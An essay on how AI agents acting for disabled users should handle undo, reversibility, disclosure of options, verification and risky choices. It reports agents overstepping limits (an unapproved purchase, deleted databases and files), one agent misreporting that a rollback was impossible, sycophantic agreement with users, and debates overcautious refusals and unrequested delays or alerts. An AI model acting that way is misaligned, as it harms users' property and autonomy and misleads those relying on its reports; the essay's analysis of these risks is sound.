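The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). Criterion 3.3.4 treats undoing an action as an alternative to checking it beforehand. According to W3C's *Error Prevention (Legal, Financial, Data)*, the criterion covers web pages that create legal commitments (such as loans, wills and marriage licences) or financial transactions for the user, change or delete stored data that the user controls, or submit the user's test answers.

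Such a page must meet at least one of three conditions. The user can reverse the submission ("Reversible"), the page checks the entries for input errors and lets the user correct them ("Checked"), or the user can review, correct and confirm the information before it becomes final ("Confirmed"). W3C's main example is buying a non-refundable air ticket for the wrong day. W3C does not want to require confirmation every time someone saves a document. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.6 Error Prevention (All)* describes a stricter criterion, which applies the same requirement to everything a user submits.

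An agent can book a flight for the wrong day on a page that meets WCAG 3.3.4. The "Checked" option won't catch the mistake, because W3C defines an input error as information that the page does not accept, and the page accepts any valid date. Under "Confirmed", the airline shows a review page, but the agent may click through it without telling the traveller. The criterion applies to the web page, so the airline has met it even if the traveller never saw the review. Unless the agent shows the traveller the review page, the traveller can rely only on being able to reverse the booking.

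The weakness of "Checked" was known before the criterion entered WCAG 2.0 in 2008. In a 2005 W3C draft, a drafter commented that the criterion concerned entries that a website allows but the user did not intend. Gilman (2007) objected that automatic checks cannot confirm what a user meant, just as a spell checker misses a wrong word that is spelled correctly. The working group kept the option because a full review at the last step might not suit complicated transactions. The criterion remains in version 2.2, which mostly repeats version 2.1 (Lauke, 2023).

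A W3C draft of WCAG 3.0 would require data-entry pages to offer a review or error correction, except when they save entries automatically or make them reversible. This exception seems too broad for agents, since automatically saving a wrong answer does not correct it. The exception can still be changed, because AbilityNet's *WCAG 3.0 overview and update 2026* forecasts a final version no earlier than 2028.

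### What an undo button is worth

The rule for when to ask depends on L, the loss from a wrong pick. If the user can undo the action, that loss is

L = d × u + (1 − d) × W

where d is the chance that the user notices in time, u is the cost of undoing, and W is the full loss if the mistake stands.

Suppose undoing a mistake takes 20 seconds and the user would give up 600 seconds to avoid the full loss. A user who can watch the screen might notice 95% of mistakes, so the expected loss per mistake, L, is 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 600, or 49 seconds. A blind user who hears only "done" might notice 30%, which makes L 426 seconds, almost nine times as large, even with the same undo button.

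If an agent is 80% sure of its pick, guessing takes up an average of about 10 seconds of the first user's time and about 85 seconds of the second's. If either user would need 20 seconds to answer a question, the agent should guess for the first and ask the second.

Nobody seems to have measured d for blind people using agents. It may be very low for silent choices, since participants in the field study by Peng and colleagues seldom knew there was a choice. If d were 0.05, L would be 571 seconds, hardly better than having no undo button.

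For the blind user in the example, making the undo instant would only reduce L from 426 to 420, while doubling the chance of noticing a mistake to 60% would reduce it to 252. Someone with a motor disability may notice 95% of mistakes but need 200 seconds to work through the undo menu. L is then 220, and a quicker undo would reduce it a great deal.

The formula also leaves out the value to the user of making the choice themselves. Being able to undo an action is enough when the user will probably notice it, can easily reverse its effects, and doesn't mind having left the choice to the agent.

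### What can be restored

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). An action is restorable (R1) only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the user or agent can return to that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. It is compensable (R2) if a further step can produce an acceptable result at a known, limited cost, such as returning a coat and paying the postage. It is hard to recover from (R3) if the remedy needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort.

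Their definitions suggest the following classes for four everyday actions.

| Action | What the user can do afterwards | What may remain | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting an item in a basket | Take it out | Usually nothing | Restorable |
| Sending a message to a sister | Delete it or apologise | She has read it | Irreversible |
| Cancelling a benefit claim | Ask an official to reinstate it and pay the arrears | Missed rent, weeks of worry | Hard to recover |
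| Disclosing a diagnosis to an employer | Ask the employer to keep it private | The employer knows | Irreversible |

A text about running late and the disclosure of a diagnosis are in the same reversibility class, although the text harms nobody and the disclosure may lead to someone losing a job. Waghmare and Sufi stress that reversibility does not measure how serious an action is, so an agent also needs an estimate of W.

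They recommend that agents never take R4 actions without authorisation. If this meant approving each sentence twice, it would be unworkable for a person who speaks through a device, because no sentence can be undone once somebody has heard it. A standing instruction could authorise routine messages, such as telling the driver that the user is on the way down, while the user would still approve medical information each time.

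### Ways to make actions undoable

The simplest precaution is to have the agent write a draft and let the user submit it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rates drafting as fully reversible, and payments and regulatory filings as irreversible. A benefits form is also easy to change until it is submitted. But drafts can disappear. When Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs and restored them, unsaved text in an ordinary text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. Someone who types by eye gaze could lose an hour's work this way. Text survived in every browser if the page had saved it after each change.

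Staging means collecting several changes and applying them together, as a shopping basket does. An agent could prepare a change of address for the bank, the doctor and the electricity company, then submit all three when the user is ready. But some websites apply each change immediately, and tickets can sell out while a booking waits.

Delayed sending holds an action for a time so that the user can cancel it. A draft guide from W3C (2007) lists a stated period for changing or cancelling an order as one way to meet WCAG success criterion 3.3.4. The delay has to be long enough for the particular user. Some apps show an "Undo" button in a small message that vanishes after a few seconds. O'Hara (2019), in *a toast to a11y toasts*, warns that people who magnify part of the screen may never see such messages, and suggests letting users set how long they stay. Accessibility specialists disagree about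 whether every vanishing message breaks WCAG's rule on time limits. Vispero regards messages that disappear too quickly as a failure, while Livesey (2025) would exempt those that require no action. A message with an undo button would not qualify, because the button is useless unless the user can press it. An agent could wait to start the countdown until the user has heard what it is about to send. Even then, delays don't suit live conversation or urgent messages.

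Snapshots save a copy of a file or setting before the agent changes it, but restoring that copy can erase other people's later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then restored the original. The later edit was lost in all eight tests. A support worker's correction to a form could be lost the same way if the agent had worked on the form first. A program that compared the versions could remove the agent's edit and keep the later one if they were in different paragraphs. When both edits affected the same line, the program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

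Rolling back an agent's memory is easier than reversing its actions, but achieves less. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent has in its context, which software can always cut back, from changes to the outside world, which software can only partly reverse. For example, deleting a conversation with an agent does not cancel the taxi it booked.

A spending limit can reduce W, although it does not make anything reversible. If an agent can spend at most £40 a week, the user can lose no more than £40 a week in payments. The agent could still buy the wrong thing every week, and even a cheap snack can be harmful if it contains something the user is allergic to.

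An accessible log could list each of the agent's actions with an undo button and a deadline for using it. The log only helps people who open it, and undoing one entry may leave its consequences in place. If the agent wrongly recorded that the shopper prefers lemon, deleting that note will not reverse the orders it led to. The system can find those orders only if it recorded which ones relied on the note. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability, and that undoing outside effects such as payments was rarer still.

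### Can an agent tell what it can undo?

Developers often connect agents to other software through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets a tool's maker label it as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 such tools and compared their classes with those implied by the makers' labels. The classes differed for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, about a quarter. Under the makers' labels, 20 tools that needed approval in Waghmare and Sufi's classification could have run without it, and 41 that did not need approval would have required it.

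It isn't clear which labels are more accurate. When Sufi reviewed a selection of the tools with AI suggestions, 75 of 148 ratings matched the original classes, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The disagreements were partly about definitions, such as whether a change that sends somebody a notification still counts as restorable. There was only one reviewer, who was also a co-author, so the 51% match doesn't measure accuracy, but it suggests that even people who know the definitions well can struggle to apply them.

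Classifying actions this way did not reduce interruptions either. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs of harmless tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model. The rules would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under a cruder rule that only separated reading from writing. Only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without a request for approval. The rules would have improved security, however, by stopping all 29 malicious actions that the researchers could identify, compared with 18 under the cruder rule. All of that improvement came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data.

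*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that blocks an action unless it can find a way to undo or compensate for it. A person first lists which actions reverse or compensate for which others. Each step then gets a score from 0 (irreversible) to 1, and a sequence of steps gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. For example, if the cancellation fee for a booking counts as a 30% loss, the booking scores at most 0.7, and the program blocks it because the minimum is 0.80.

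On simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company, this improved average results in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type. Weak models gained most on airline tasks, where Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.291 to 0.473. The score of the stronger Qwen3.5 27B fell from 0.660 to 0.541, possibly because a competent agent's irreversible actions are usually ones the customer wanted. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the program may still have stopped some harmful mistakes. But refusing every irreversible action would also take choices away from disabled users, who are entitled to cancel their own bookings.

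### Mistakes by agents in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen without his approval, for $31.43 including delivery. That July, Replit's coding agent deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database. It told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. A user therefore shouldn't rely on what an agent says about what can be recovered, especially just after it has made a mistake.

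Other agents have deleted data faster than anyone could react. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding tool Cursor deleted a company database in nine seconds. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that speed, a stop button would have been little use, even to someone who could reach it at once.

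Whether people got their work back depended largely on whether another copy existed. In November 2026, the law professor William Baude had Claude renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The makers of a television programme apparently fared worse, losing months of work on a finished season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

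These cases are a poor guide to how often agents make mistakes, or which kinds are most common, because some mistakes are more likely to be reported than others. The loss of a database is more likely to make the news than a wrong answer on a benefits form, which even the claimant may not notice.

### Getting out of a contract

If an agent buys something the user didn't want, the user may have a legal right to reverse the purchase. The strongest general protection is in the European Union, where the Consumer Rights Directive lets people withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of delivery. They may have to pay the return postage, but they don't have to give a reason, so it doesn't matter whether the person or the agent made the mistake. Since June 2026, EU law has also required online sellers to provide a function on their websites that lets customers withdraw from a purchase.

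The directive's right to withdraw does not cover fresh food, made-to-order goods, hotel rooms for particular dates or air tickets, so it would not have helped a European with Fowler's eggs or W3C's ticket for the wrong day. Buyers in the United States have no general right to return online purchases, although many shops accept returns. Airlines there must let customers either hold a fare or cancel a booking without penalty for 24 hours if the flight is at least a week away, but this does not help a traveller who notices the wrong date on the third day.

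Without a right to withdraw, a buyer has to argue that the contract was a mistake, which seldom works unless the seller knew or should have known about it. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal refused to treat as void cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the winning side's programmer had known and found no knowledge of the other side's mistake.

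The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, is more helpful to individuals. It lets a person cancel a transaction after making an error with a seller's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must also tell the seller promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. The Act refers to an error "made by the individual", so a court might not apply it to an error by the individual's own agent. Most online shops also have a review page, which a seller could argue was the chance to correct the error, even if only the agent saw it.

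Consumer law is little help with a cancelled benefit claim or a disclosed diagnosis, because neither is a purchase. The claimant would depend on the benefit agency's own procedures and deadlines to reinstate the claim.

Courts in many countries can also set aside a contract because one party lacked the mental ability to make it. A lawyer might try this if an agent bought something expensive for a woman with an intellectual disability. It could get her money back, but the lawyer would have to argue that she lacked legal capacity, even though the agent made the mistake, and sellers would then have a reason to refuse her next order. A claim against the company behind the agent would be fairer to her, though the company's terms of service may limit what she can recover.

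## What does a user need to be told in order to choose and to check?

An undo button does not help someone who never learns that anything went wrong. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, describe two near misses from a survey of AI users in the United States. One person used AI to read and complete tax forms that did not work with a screen reader. The AI supplied information that would have led to serious filing mistakes, which the person avoided by checking with a human. Another person asked how to use a tube of skin medication, and the AI replied, "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". That error was obvious, but the person might not have noticed a wrong dose that sounded plausible.

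The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026) draws on the same survey, which included 290 blind or low-vision people who used AI to describe pictures or read text. Of these, 61 (21%) said a mistake had hurt them, compared with 9% of nondisabled users. Heavier use probably explains part of the gap, since about half of the blind and low-vision users relied on such descriptions every day and only 9% of sighted users did. But people can report only the mistakes they discovered, so the true figure for blind users may be higher.

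Before a choice, an agent's user needs to know that options exist, how they differ and which ones the agent left out. While the agent works, the user needs to know its status in a form they can perceive. Afterwards, they need evidence of the result beyond the agent's own report.

Suppose an agent searches for Friday flights from Leeds to Dublin and finds 14. The table shows what the agent might tell a blind woman who uses a screen reader and a man with an intellectual disability who uses easy-read text (short sentences in everyday words, usually with pictures).

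| Moment | Screen-reader user | Easy-read user |
|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | "14 flights. Three are direct, cheapest first: £38 at 6.10 am, £55 at 1.30 pm, £61 at 5.45 pm with a large bag. No refunds on these three. The other 11 change planes and cost more." | "3 flights go straight to Dublin. Flight 1 costs £38. It leaves at 6.10 in the morning. If you cannot go, you do not get your money back." Buttons lead to the next flight and to the other 11. |
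| During the booking | "On the payment page. Nothing bought yet." | "You have not paid yet," with a picture and a large stop button |
| Afterwards | A link to the booking on the airline's own website, where her screen reader reads the name, date and price | The date from the airline's email next to a calendar, with the airline's phone number |

### Explaining the options

The woman can get a lot from one compact message, and a form like Morae's would let her jump to the flight that interests her. The man may need to hear about one flight at a time, and may need help understanding what the facts mean for him. "6.10 in the morning" is plain English, but he might not work out that he would have to leave home before the buses start. Irish law expects a decision-making assistant to explain consequences like this. Telling him also makes the early flight sound worse, so the agent should be just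 as concrete about the afternoon flight, which costs £17 more, perhaps the price of an evening at the cinema.

Short sentences do not guarantee understanding. *The Evidence for Easy-Read for People With Intellectual Disabilities* (Sutherland and Isherwood, 2016) reviewed the research and found mixed results. In *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (Säuberli et al., 2024), people with and without intellectual disabilities read German texts on a tablet, some in their original form and others simplified by people or software. For the readers with intellectual disabilities, comprehension questions were a more reliable measure than reading speed or the readers' own ratings of difficulty.

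An agent therefore learns little by asking the man whether he understands. It could instead ask what happens to his money if he is ill on Friday. If he gets this wrong, the agent should explain again in another way. It should not require a correct answer before he may choose, because that would bring back the kind of assessment the UN Committee objects to.

### How a summary steers the choice

Someone has to decide to list the direct flights first and describe 11 others in a single sentence, and that decision influences what the user picks, even if no influence is intended. Experiments have shown that the order of options, omissions, wording and defaults all affect what people choose.

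Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, used data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some visitors hotels in random order. People were more likely to click on a hotel near the top of the list, but once they had clicked, its position did not affect whether they booked it. Order therefore seems to influence choices mainly by affecting which options people look at. Order may matter more to people who listen to a list than to those who scan it. Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, cite research in which 80% of blind users opened only the top two search results.

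People are also bad at noticing what is missing. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be to blame. Some saw a version without major causes such as the battery and the fuel system. They should have added all the failures from the missing causes to "other problems", but they added only a small part of them. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. Kodandaram and colleagues interviewed a blind woman who had read only praise for a piece of software because her screen reader did not announce the button that revealed the negative reviews.

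Wording can change a choice even when the facts stay the same. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked people to choose between surgery and radiotherapy for lung cancer. Surgery offered better long-term survival but carried a 10% risk of dying during treatment. Radiotherapy was the choice of 18% of people when the figures were given as how many patients lived, and of 44% when the same figures were given as how many died. An agent could describe a flight as on time nine days in ten or late one day in ten.

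The user's wording can also affect a model's answer. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) gives an example of someone asking Google's Gemini about an outfit. Gemini answered that the clothes didn't really match when asked "Do they match?", but described them as a fairly standard casual combination when asked whether they went well with each other.

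Defaults are the strongest of these influences for anyone who finds it tiring to change a setting. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When they had to opt in, 42% agreed; when they had to opt out, 82% stayed in; and with no default, 79% agreed. The opt-out default was close to what people chose without a default, so a default can serve most people well, but nobody could have known that without asking some people the question with no default. Airlines often set the defaults on booking forms, and they earn money from seats and insurance.

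None of these experiments involved an AI agent or set out to study disabled people, so they cannot show how large the effects would be for the two travellers. The effects are unlikely to reverse, though, because someone who hears the options one at a time or tires quickly has more reason to take the first acceptable one.

A realistic aim is for the user to set the order of the flights and the exclusions, or at least to know about them. No summary is neutral, because any list has to start somewhere, and a user who hears all 14 flights may have stopped paying attention by the tenth. The agent can say "cheapest first", say how many flights it left out and explain why. It can describe every flight by the same features in the same terms, and avoid words such as "best" unless the user has defined them. If the agent's maker earns a commission on one of the flights, the user should hear that before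 choosing. A warning alone may not be enough, because people who wrote with slanted AI suggestions shifted their opinions even when researchers had warned them.

Easy-read text needs particular care because it uses so few words. If an agent writes "Flight 2 is a good flight", the sentence is easy to read, but the agent has already made the choice for the user.

### Detail and listening time

If the agent described each of the 14 flights in 30 words, the woman would have to listen to 420 words, which takes two minutes and 20 seconds at 180 words a minute. A summary of about 45 words would take 15 seconds. Many screen-reader users listen faster, but the full list would still take them about nine times as long as the summary.

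Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Say It My Way*, studied how blind people try to control this kind of length. Eleven blind people learned some ways of steering Be My AI, an app that describes photographs and answers questions about them, then used it in daily life for ten days and kept diaries. The researchers collected 418 interactions, 363 from the diaries. In the diaries, the median user typed or dictated 10 words in an interaction and received 160. Some conversations ran to 21 turns.

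The app described each photo before the user could ask anything, and six participants found this a serious limitation. One complained that she got a lot of unwanted information about a room when she already had a question in mind. In the laboratory, the researchers had suggested asking for less detail, stating a purpose or giving reasons for a request. Participants used some of these techniques at home but mostly asked ordinary questions. Many also broke a task into smaller questions, such as which shelf a box was on and whether anything stood in front of it. The app could not keep preferences between sessions, so participants had to repeat them.

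What they wanted depended on the situation. A man getting ready to go out suggested a "hurry" button that would let the app simply tell him his clothes had no stain. A woman reading a long restaurant menu found that the app kept leaving out whole sections. She wanted it to list the sections first, then let her ask about one. Several others also preferred an overview followed by details on request.

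For the flight, this suggests a short message that always includes how many options there are, the differences that could change the user's mind, and what the agent excluded. Everything else can wait until the user asks. A hurry mode could shorten the description of each flight, but it should keep the sentence about refunds. Looking into the details may also help people catch errors. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites a study in which blind people became more sceptical of AI mistakes when they explored an image by touch, in layers, rather than reading a caption.

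### Following the booking

Once the woman has chosen the 1.30 flight, she needs to know when the price changes, when the agent is waiting for her and whether it has bought anything, but she doesn't need to hear about every click. Web developers can mark a status message so that a screen reader finishes the current sentence before announcing it. For the man, "You have not paid yet" is more useful than a progress bar because he then knows he can still stop.

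*Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* introduces NeXUI, a test of whether agents can keep a user informed in this way. It has 225 tasks on 16 web interfaces, and the agent must explain each step as it takes it. The explanation has to match the page, so the agent may not report that a setting has changed before the page shows the change. In 43 of the tasks, the agent should stop and ask for approval. In one of these, it fills in a payment to a contact but must not press the final button.

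Gemini 3.5 Flash did best of three Google models tested in 2026, succeeding on 44% of a sample of 25 tasks. Its explanations scored 0.74, compared with 0.40 for the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The success rate probably understates what agents can do, because the models received a text version of each page without a screenshot, and an agent would fail if it took a sensible route other than the one recorded for the task.

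The explanation score has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't measure whether the agent mentions alternatives. It measures whether an explanation is concise, whether it fits the action, the page and the user's goal, and whether the agent mentions that it needs approval. An agent could put the cheapest flight in the basket, describe this accurately and score well without mentioning a flight that left at a more convenient time for £17 more. The paper also reports no test with blind users, who might find an accurate explanation of every step exhausting.

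### Checking the result

Checking whether an agent's report is true takes time and effort, though often very little when the user can see what the report describes. In *NavSight in the Wild* (2026), low-vision people used an app that highlighted objects on a live camera picture, and all of them noticed recognition errors by comparing the highlights with what they could see. Errors are harder to catch without that comparison. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites a study in which blind and low-vision people used an app to identify groceries and caught only half of its mistakes, even after repeated attempts.

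Kodandaram and colleagues interviewed 14 blind people, who described how the AI chatbots they used for computer help sometimes invented menus and buttons. A sighted person can see at a glance that a button isn't there, but a blind person may have to go through the whole window with a screen reader to be sure, and may first suspect that they made a mistake. Some said they would rather hear "I don't know". One wanted instructions to include what the screen reader should say if a step had worked, which would make checking much quicker.

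For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people in 2023 about how they check what AI apps tell them. Participants shook tins, felt the fabric of shirts, compared apps and asked sighted people. One had Be My AI read the extension number on his office phone, then called the number to see whether the phone would ring. The school counsellor answered instead, which showed that the number was wrong. The call was a good check because its result did not depend on the app.

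People also put more effort into checking when the stakes were higher. In the diary study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, participants accepted answers about food and clothing fairly readily but wanted a sighted person to confirm anything about medication. A few accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine dials, which were hard to check.

This behaviour makes sense as a calculation. Let q be the chance that the agent's report is wrong, s the share of errors that a check would reveal, W again the loss if an error stands, and v the verification cost. Checking is worthwhile when

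q × s × W > v

Suppose the woman would give up ten hours (36,000 seconds) to avoid flying on the wrong day, and needs 90 seconds to find her booking on the airline's website. If that check would reveal any error, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong date is above 1 in 400. If she would give up only 300 seconds to avoid a middle seat, checking the seat is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 30%, or above 5% if a direct link cuts the check to 15 seconds. Asking the agent whether it is sure takes even less time, but may reveal almost none of its errors.

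The link should open the airline's own page as text that her screen reader can read. If the agent reads the page to her, she again has to trust what it says. The man has a harder problem, because an airline's confirmation email is rarely in easy-read, so somebody has to simplify it. The agent could leave the airline's original date visible beside its own version, so that he can check both against a calendar. He could also phone the airline, or ask someone he trusts to look at the email. That person would only need to check the booking and would have no reason to revisit his choice.

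Users who find an error also need a way to correct it, and arguing with the model is unreliable. The man with the wrong extension number told Be My AI about its mistake, and it apologised. When another participant in the study by Alharbi and colleagues asked whether the "hiking pole" in a photo was a white cane, the app kept calling it a hiking pole. In the diary study, the app gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, then agreed when the user asked whether the label actually said $69.99. The lower price is more plausible, but Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues could not tell whether the model had rechecked the photo or just agreed with the user. Asking "What does the label say?" in a new conversation would be a better test.

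### Second models and confidence scores

Blind people already compare descriptions from several AI models by hand, and software can do this for them. Chen and colleagues tested this approach with 15 blind or low-vision people, using nine photographs and charts chosen because they were hard to describe. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models from 2024 and early 2025, each described every image three times. Participants then looked for unreliable claims in a single description, a list of all nine descriptions of an image, or a combined version that showed where the models agreed and disagreed.

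Participants flagged an average of 0.53 claims per image with a single description, 2.24 with the list, and 2.62 with the combined version. They correctly identified 7 false statements with a single description and 63 with the combined version. They also wrongly flagged more true statements, 13 compared with 5, partly because they distrusted details that appeared in only one model's description. One participant doubted a correct statement about Romania on a map for this reason. Thirteen of the 15 participants complained that the full list was too much to process, and 11 liked a short summary of the disagreements best.

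Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one large set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more often if both were generally accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

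Suppose an agent gets 5 bookings in 100 wrong, and a second agent repeats 3 of those mistakes and flags the other 2. Of the 98 bookings it does not flag, 3 are still wrong. Kodandaram and colleagues propose having one AI agent review another's answers before a blind user hears them, though they have not tested this. The review would probably work better if the second agent used different evidence. For the flight, it could compare the user's original request with the airline's booking record, without seeing the first agent's summary.

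Confidence scores might tell users when to check, but models often give no such signal. Hildebrandt (2026), in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, reports research in which models answered blind users' questions without indicating that their answers were guesses. Fluency can also mislead users. A participant in the experiment by Chen and colleagues judged one chart description very reliable because it contained no "perhaps", although that chart produced some of the most factual errors.

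Blind people interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues disagreed about accuracy scores. One thought that hearing "80% accurate" for a scanned document would save time, because he would know to find a human reader. Another pointed out that the app has nothing to measure its accuracy against. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gives some support to the second view. In a small, exploratory comparison on difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 and several Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong answers with high confidence. GPT-4.1's average confidence in these shared errors was between 0.84 and 0.93.

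Even an accurate score changes a decision only in some cases. The woman should check the booking's date against the airline's record almost regardless of the score, because even if the agent is 95% sure, a 5% risk is far above 1 in 400. The score is more helpful for the seat. She can skip the 90-second check if the agent is 95% sure, but the check becomes worthwhile if the agent is only 60% sure.

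A single score for the whole booking would also hide which details are uncertain. "The airport is certain, but the bag allowance may be wrong" is more useful than "92%", and it is easier to put into easy-read. People differ in how they want to be told about uncertainty. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, five participants preferred to know which models supported a claim, four preferred percentages, four wanted no indicator and two liked phrases such as "poorly supported". Users should therefore be able to choose how the agent reports uncertainty, but it should always tell them when it is unsure of something that could stop them from travelling.

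## What should an agent do when a choice looks harmful or someone else wants a say?

A user can understand every option an agent describes and still pick one that looks like a mistake. Disability services have debated since the 1960s when to let people make such choices, and much of that debate applies to AI agents.

### The dignity of risk

In 1965 Bengt Nirje, who ran a Swedish association for people with intellectual disabilities, started a club for them and college students. The students had to let the other members make their own decisions, including bad ones. "To be allowed to be human means to be allowed to fail," Nirje said, according to the Minnesota Governor's Council on Developmental Disabilities' *We are people first*. By 1970 young people with intellectual disabilities were holding national meetings. In the council's *Bengt Nirje on Normalization* (1993), Nirje recalls some appalled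 onlookers protesting that such people couldn't think and that somebody had to stop them.

Perske (1972), in *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, brought the idea to American readers after a study tour of Sweden and Denmark. He argued that people with intellectual disabilities should have a "fair and prudent share" of ordinary risks, because constant protection holds back their development and lowers them in other people's eyes. He wrote that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety". He reported that people with intellectual disabilities had to learn to travel alone to a clubroom in central Stockholm before they could become full members of one of Nirje's clubs. Leaders also took groups to unfamiliar parts of the city and expected them to find their own way home. In a workshop in Örebro, a 19-year-old man with Down's syndrome operated a punch press that could have crushed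 his hand.

The essay gives no injury figures. One method praised in it also looks doubtful, because leaders would arrange a day out and then pretend to be called away, leaving members to cope alone with a risk they had not chosen. An agent would be doing the same if it let its user make an avoidable mistake so that they would learn from it.

Carers also have a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. This duty need not conflict with the dignity of risk. One foreman Perske met had deaf workers who could not hear when a lathe was about to break, so he taught them to watch for it. But a family may sue over an injury, whereas nobody is likely to sue over an outing that never happened. This gives carers a reason to be overcautious, and companies that make agents have the same reason.

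Perske also complained that some local governments demanded an outside fire escape, special exits and special wiring before a few people with intellectual disabilities could live in a two-storey house, but asked for none of this from a family of the same size. This suggests that an agent could test an obstacle by asking whether a non-disabled customer who made the same request would meet it too.

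The test is useful but incomplete. If an agent refuses to make a payment, a customer who can use the bank's website can make it there instead. The refusal is much more serious for a disabled customer who can't use the site unaided, because they may have no other way to pay. The test also shouldn't rule out extra protection that a user has asked for.

### Money for a new friend

A man with an intellectual disability asks his agent to send £300 to a woman he met online three weeks ago so she can buy a train ticket to visit him. She could be a thief, or a friend who is short of money.

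| What the agent could do | Effect on his authorship | Effect on his safety |
|---|---|---|
| Send the money | He is the author only if he knows that this kind of fraud exists | Adds no protection |
| Warn him, then do as he says | Strengthens it, if he can follow the warning | Helps if he believes it, but a thief may have told him to ignore warnings |
| Wait a day, then ask again | Limits it for a day, but the decision stays his | Gives him time to talk to someone and weakens any pressure to hurry |
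| Decline | Removes it, if he has no other way to pay | Stops this payment, but he may try a riskier method |
| Tell his sister without asking him | May pass the decision to her, and costs him his privacy | Could stop a fraud, or end a real friendship |

The agent should start with a warning he can use, such as "Some people pretend to be friends to get money. If you send this, you may not get it back." It could also offer to buy the train ticket in the woman's name. If she is genuine, she can still visit, and a thief would get a ticket instead of £300 in cash.

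If he still wants to send the money, the agent should send it, possibly after a day's wait. The wait passes the test if the company holds every large first payment to a stranger, but not if it holds only the payments of users it has marked as disabled. The amount also matters, because losing £300 might mean missing a weekend away, while losing the rent could mean losing his home, and what he learned from the mistake would rarely justify that. The agent should refuse only on evidence that would stop it for anyone, such as a fraud report against the receiving account.

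Telling his sister without his permission is probably the worst response, though it is also the most tempting. Perske describes a couple, Bö and Marie, who worked in the same Swedish workshop and hoped to live together. The staff respected their relationship, even though it might fail and hurt them both. The man with the online friend is entitled to the same respect. The agent can ask whether he would like to talk to somebody first, and place the call if he says yes. If someone's life is in immediate danger, the agent should do what it would do for any other user.

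### A large purchase at three in the morning

A woman with bipolar disorder tells her agent at 3 am to buy a used ice-cream van for £9,000. People in a manic episode can spend money in ways they later badly regret. She may also have been planning an ice-cream business since the spring.

If the agent buys the van, it follows her current wish but does nothing to protect her. A warning that she seems manic would be a diagnosis, which the agent is not qualified to make, and would insult her if she were well. The agent could instead tell her that the van would leave her £200 for the rest of the month. Anyone might want to know that, and saying it leaves the choice with her.

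Waiting until morning does her little harm if the van will still be for sale, and it guards against an impulse. It protects her less against mania, because an episode usually lasts a week or more. Declining would take the decision away from her and might not stop the purchase, since she could ring the seller herself. Alerting her psychiatrist might get her help early, but it would disclose her private business and could lead to a hospital admission she doesn't want.

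Software might try to recognise an episode. Mouchabac, Adrien and colleagues (2021), in *Psychiatric Advance Directives and Artificial Intelligence*, list signs that a phone could detect, including agitation and a sudden increase in talking and activity. But even a fairly good detector would often be wrong about purchases. Suppose that 10 of every 100 large purchases she requests fall within an episode, and that the detector flags 8 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90. She would be well for 9 of the 17 flagged purchases. Delaying those nine overnight would be a nuisance, but refusing them would put her under a kind of guardianship that no court had approved.

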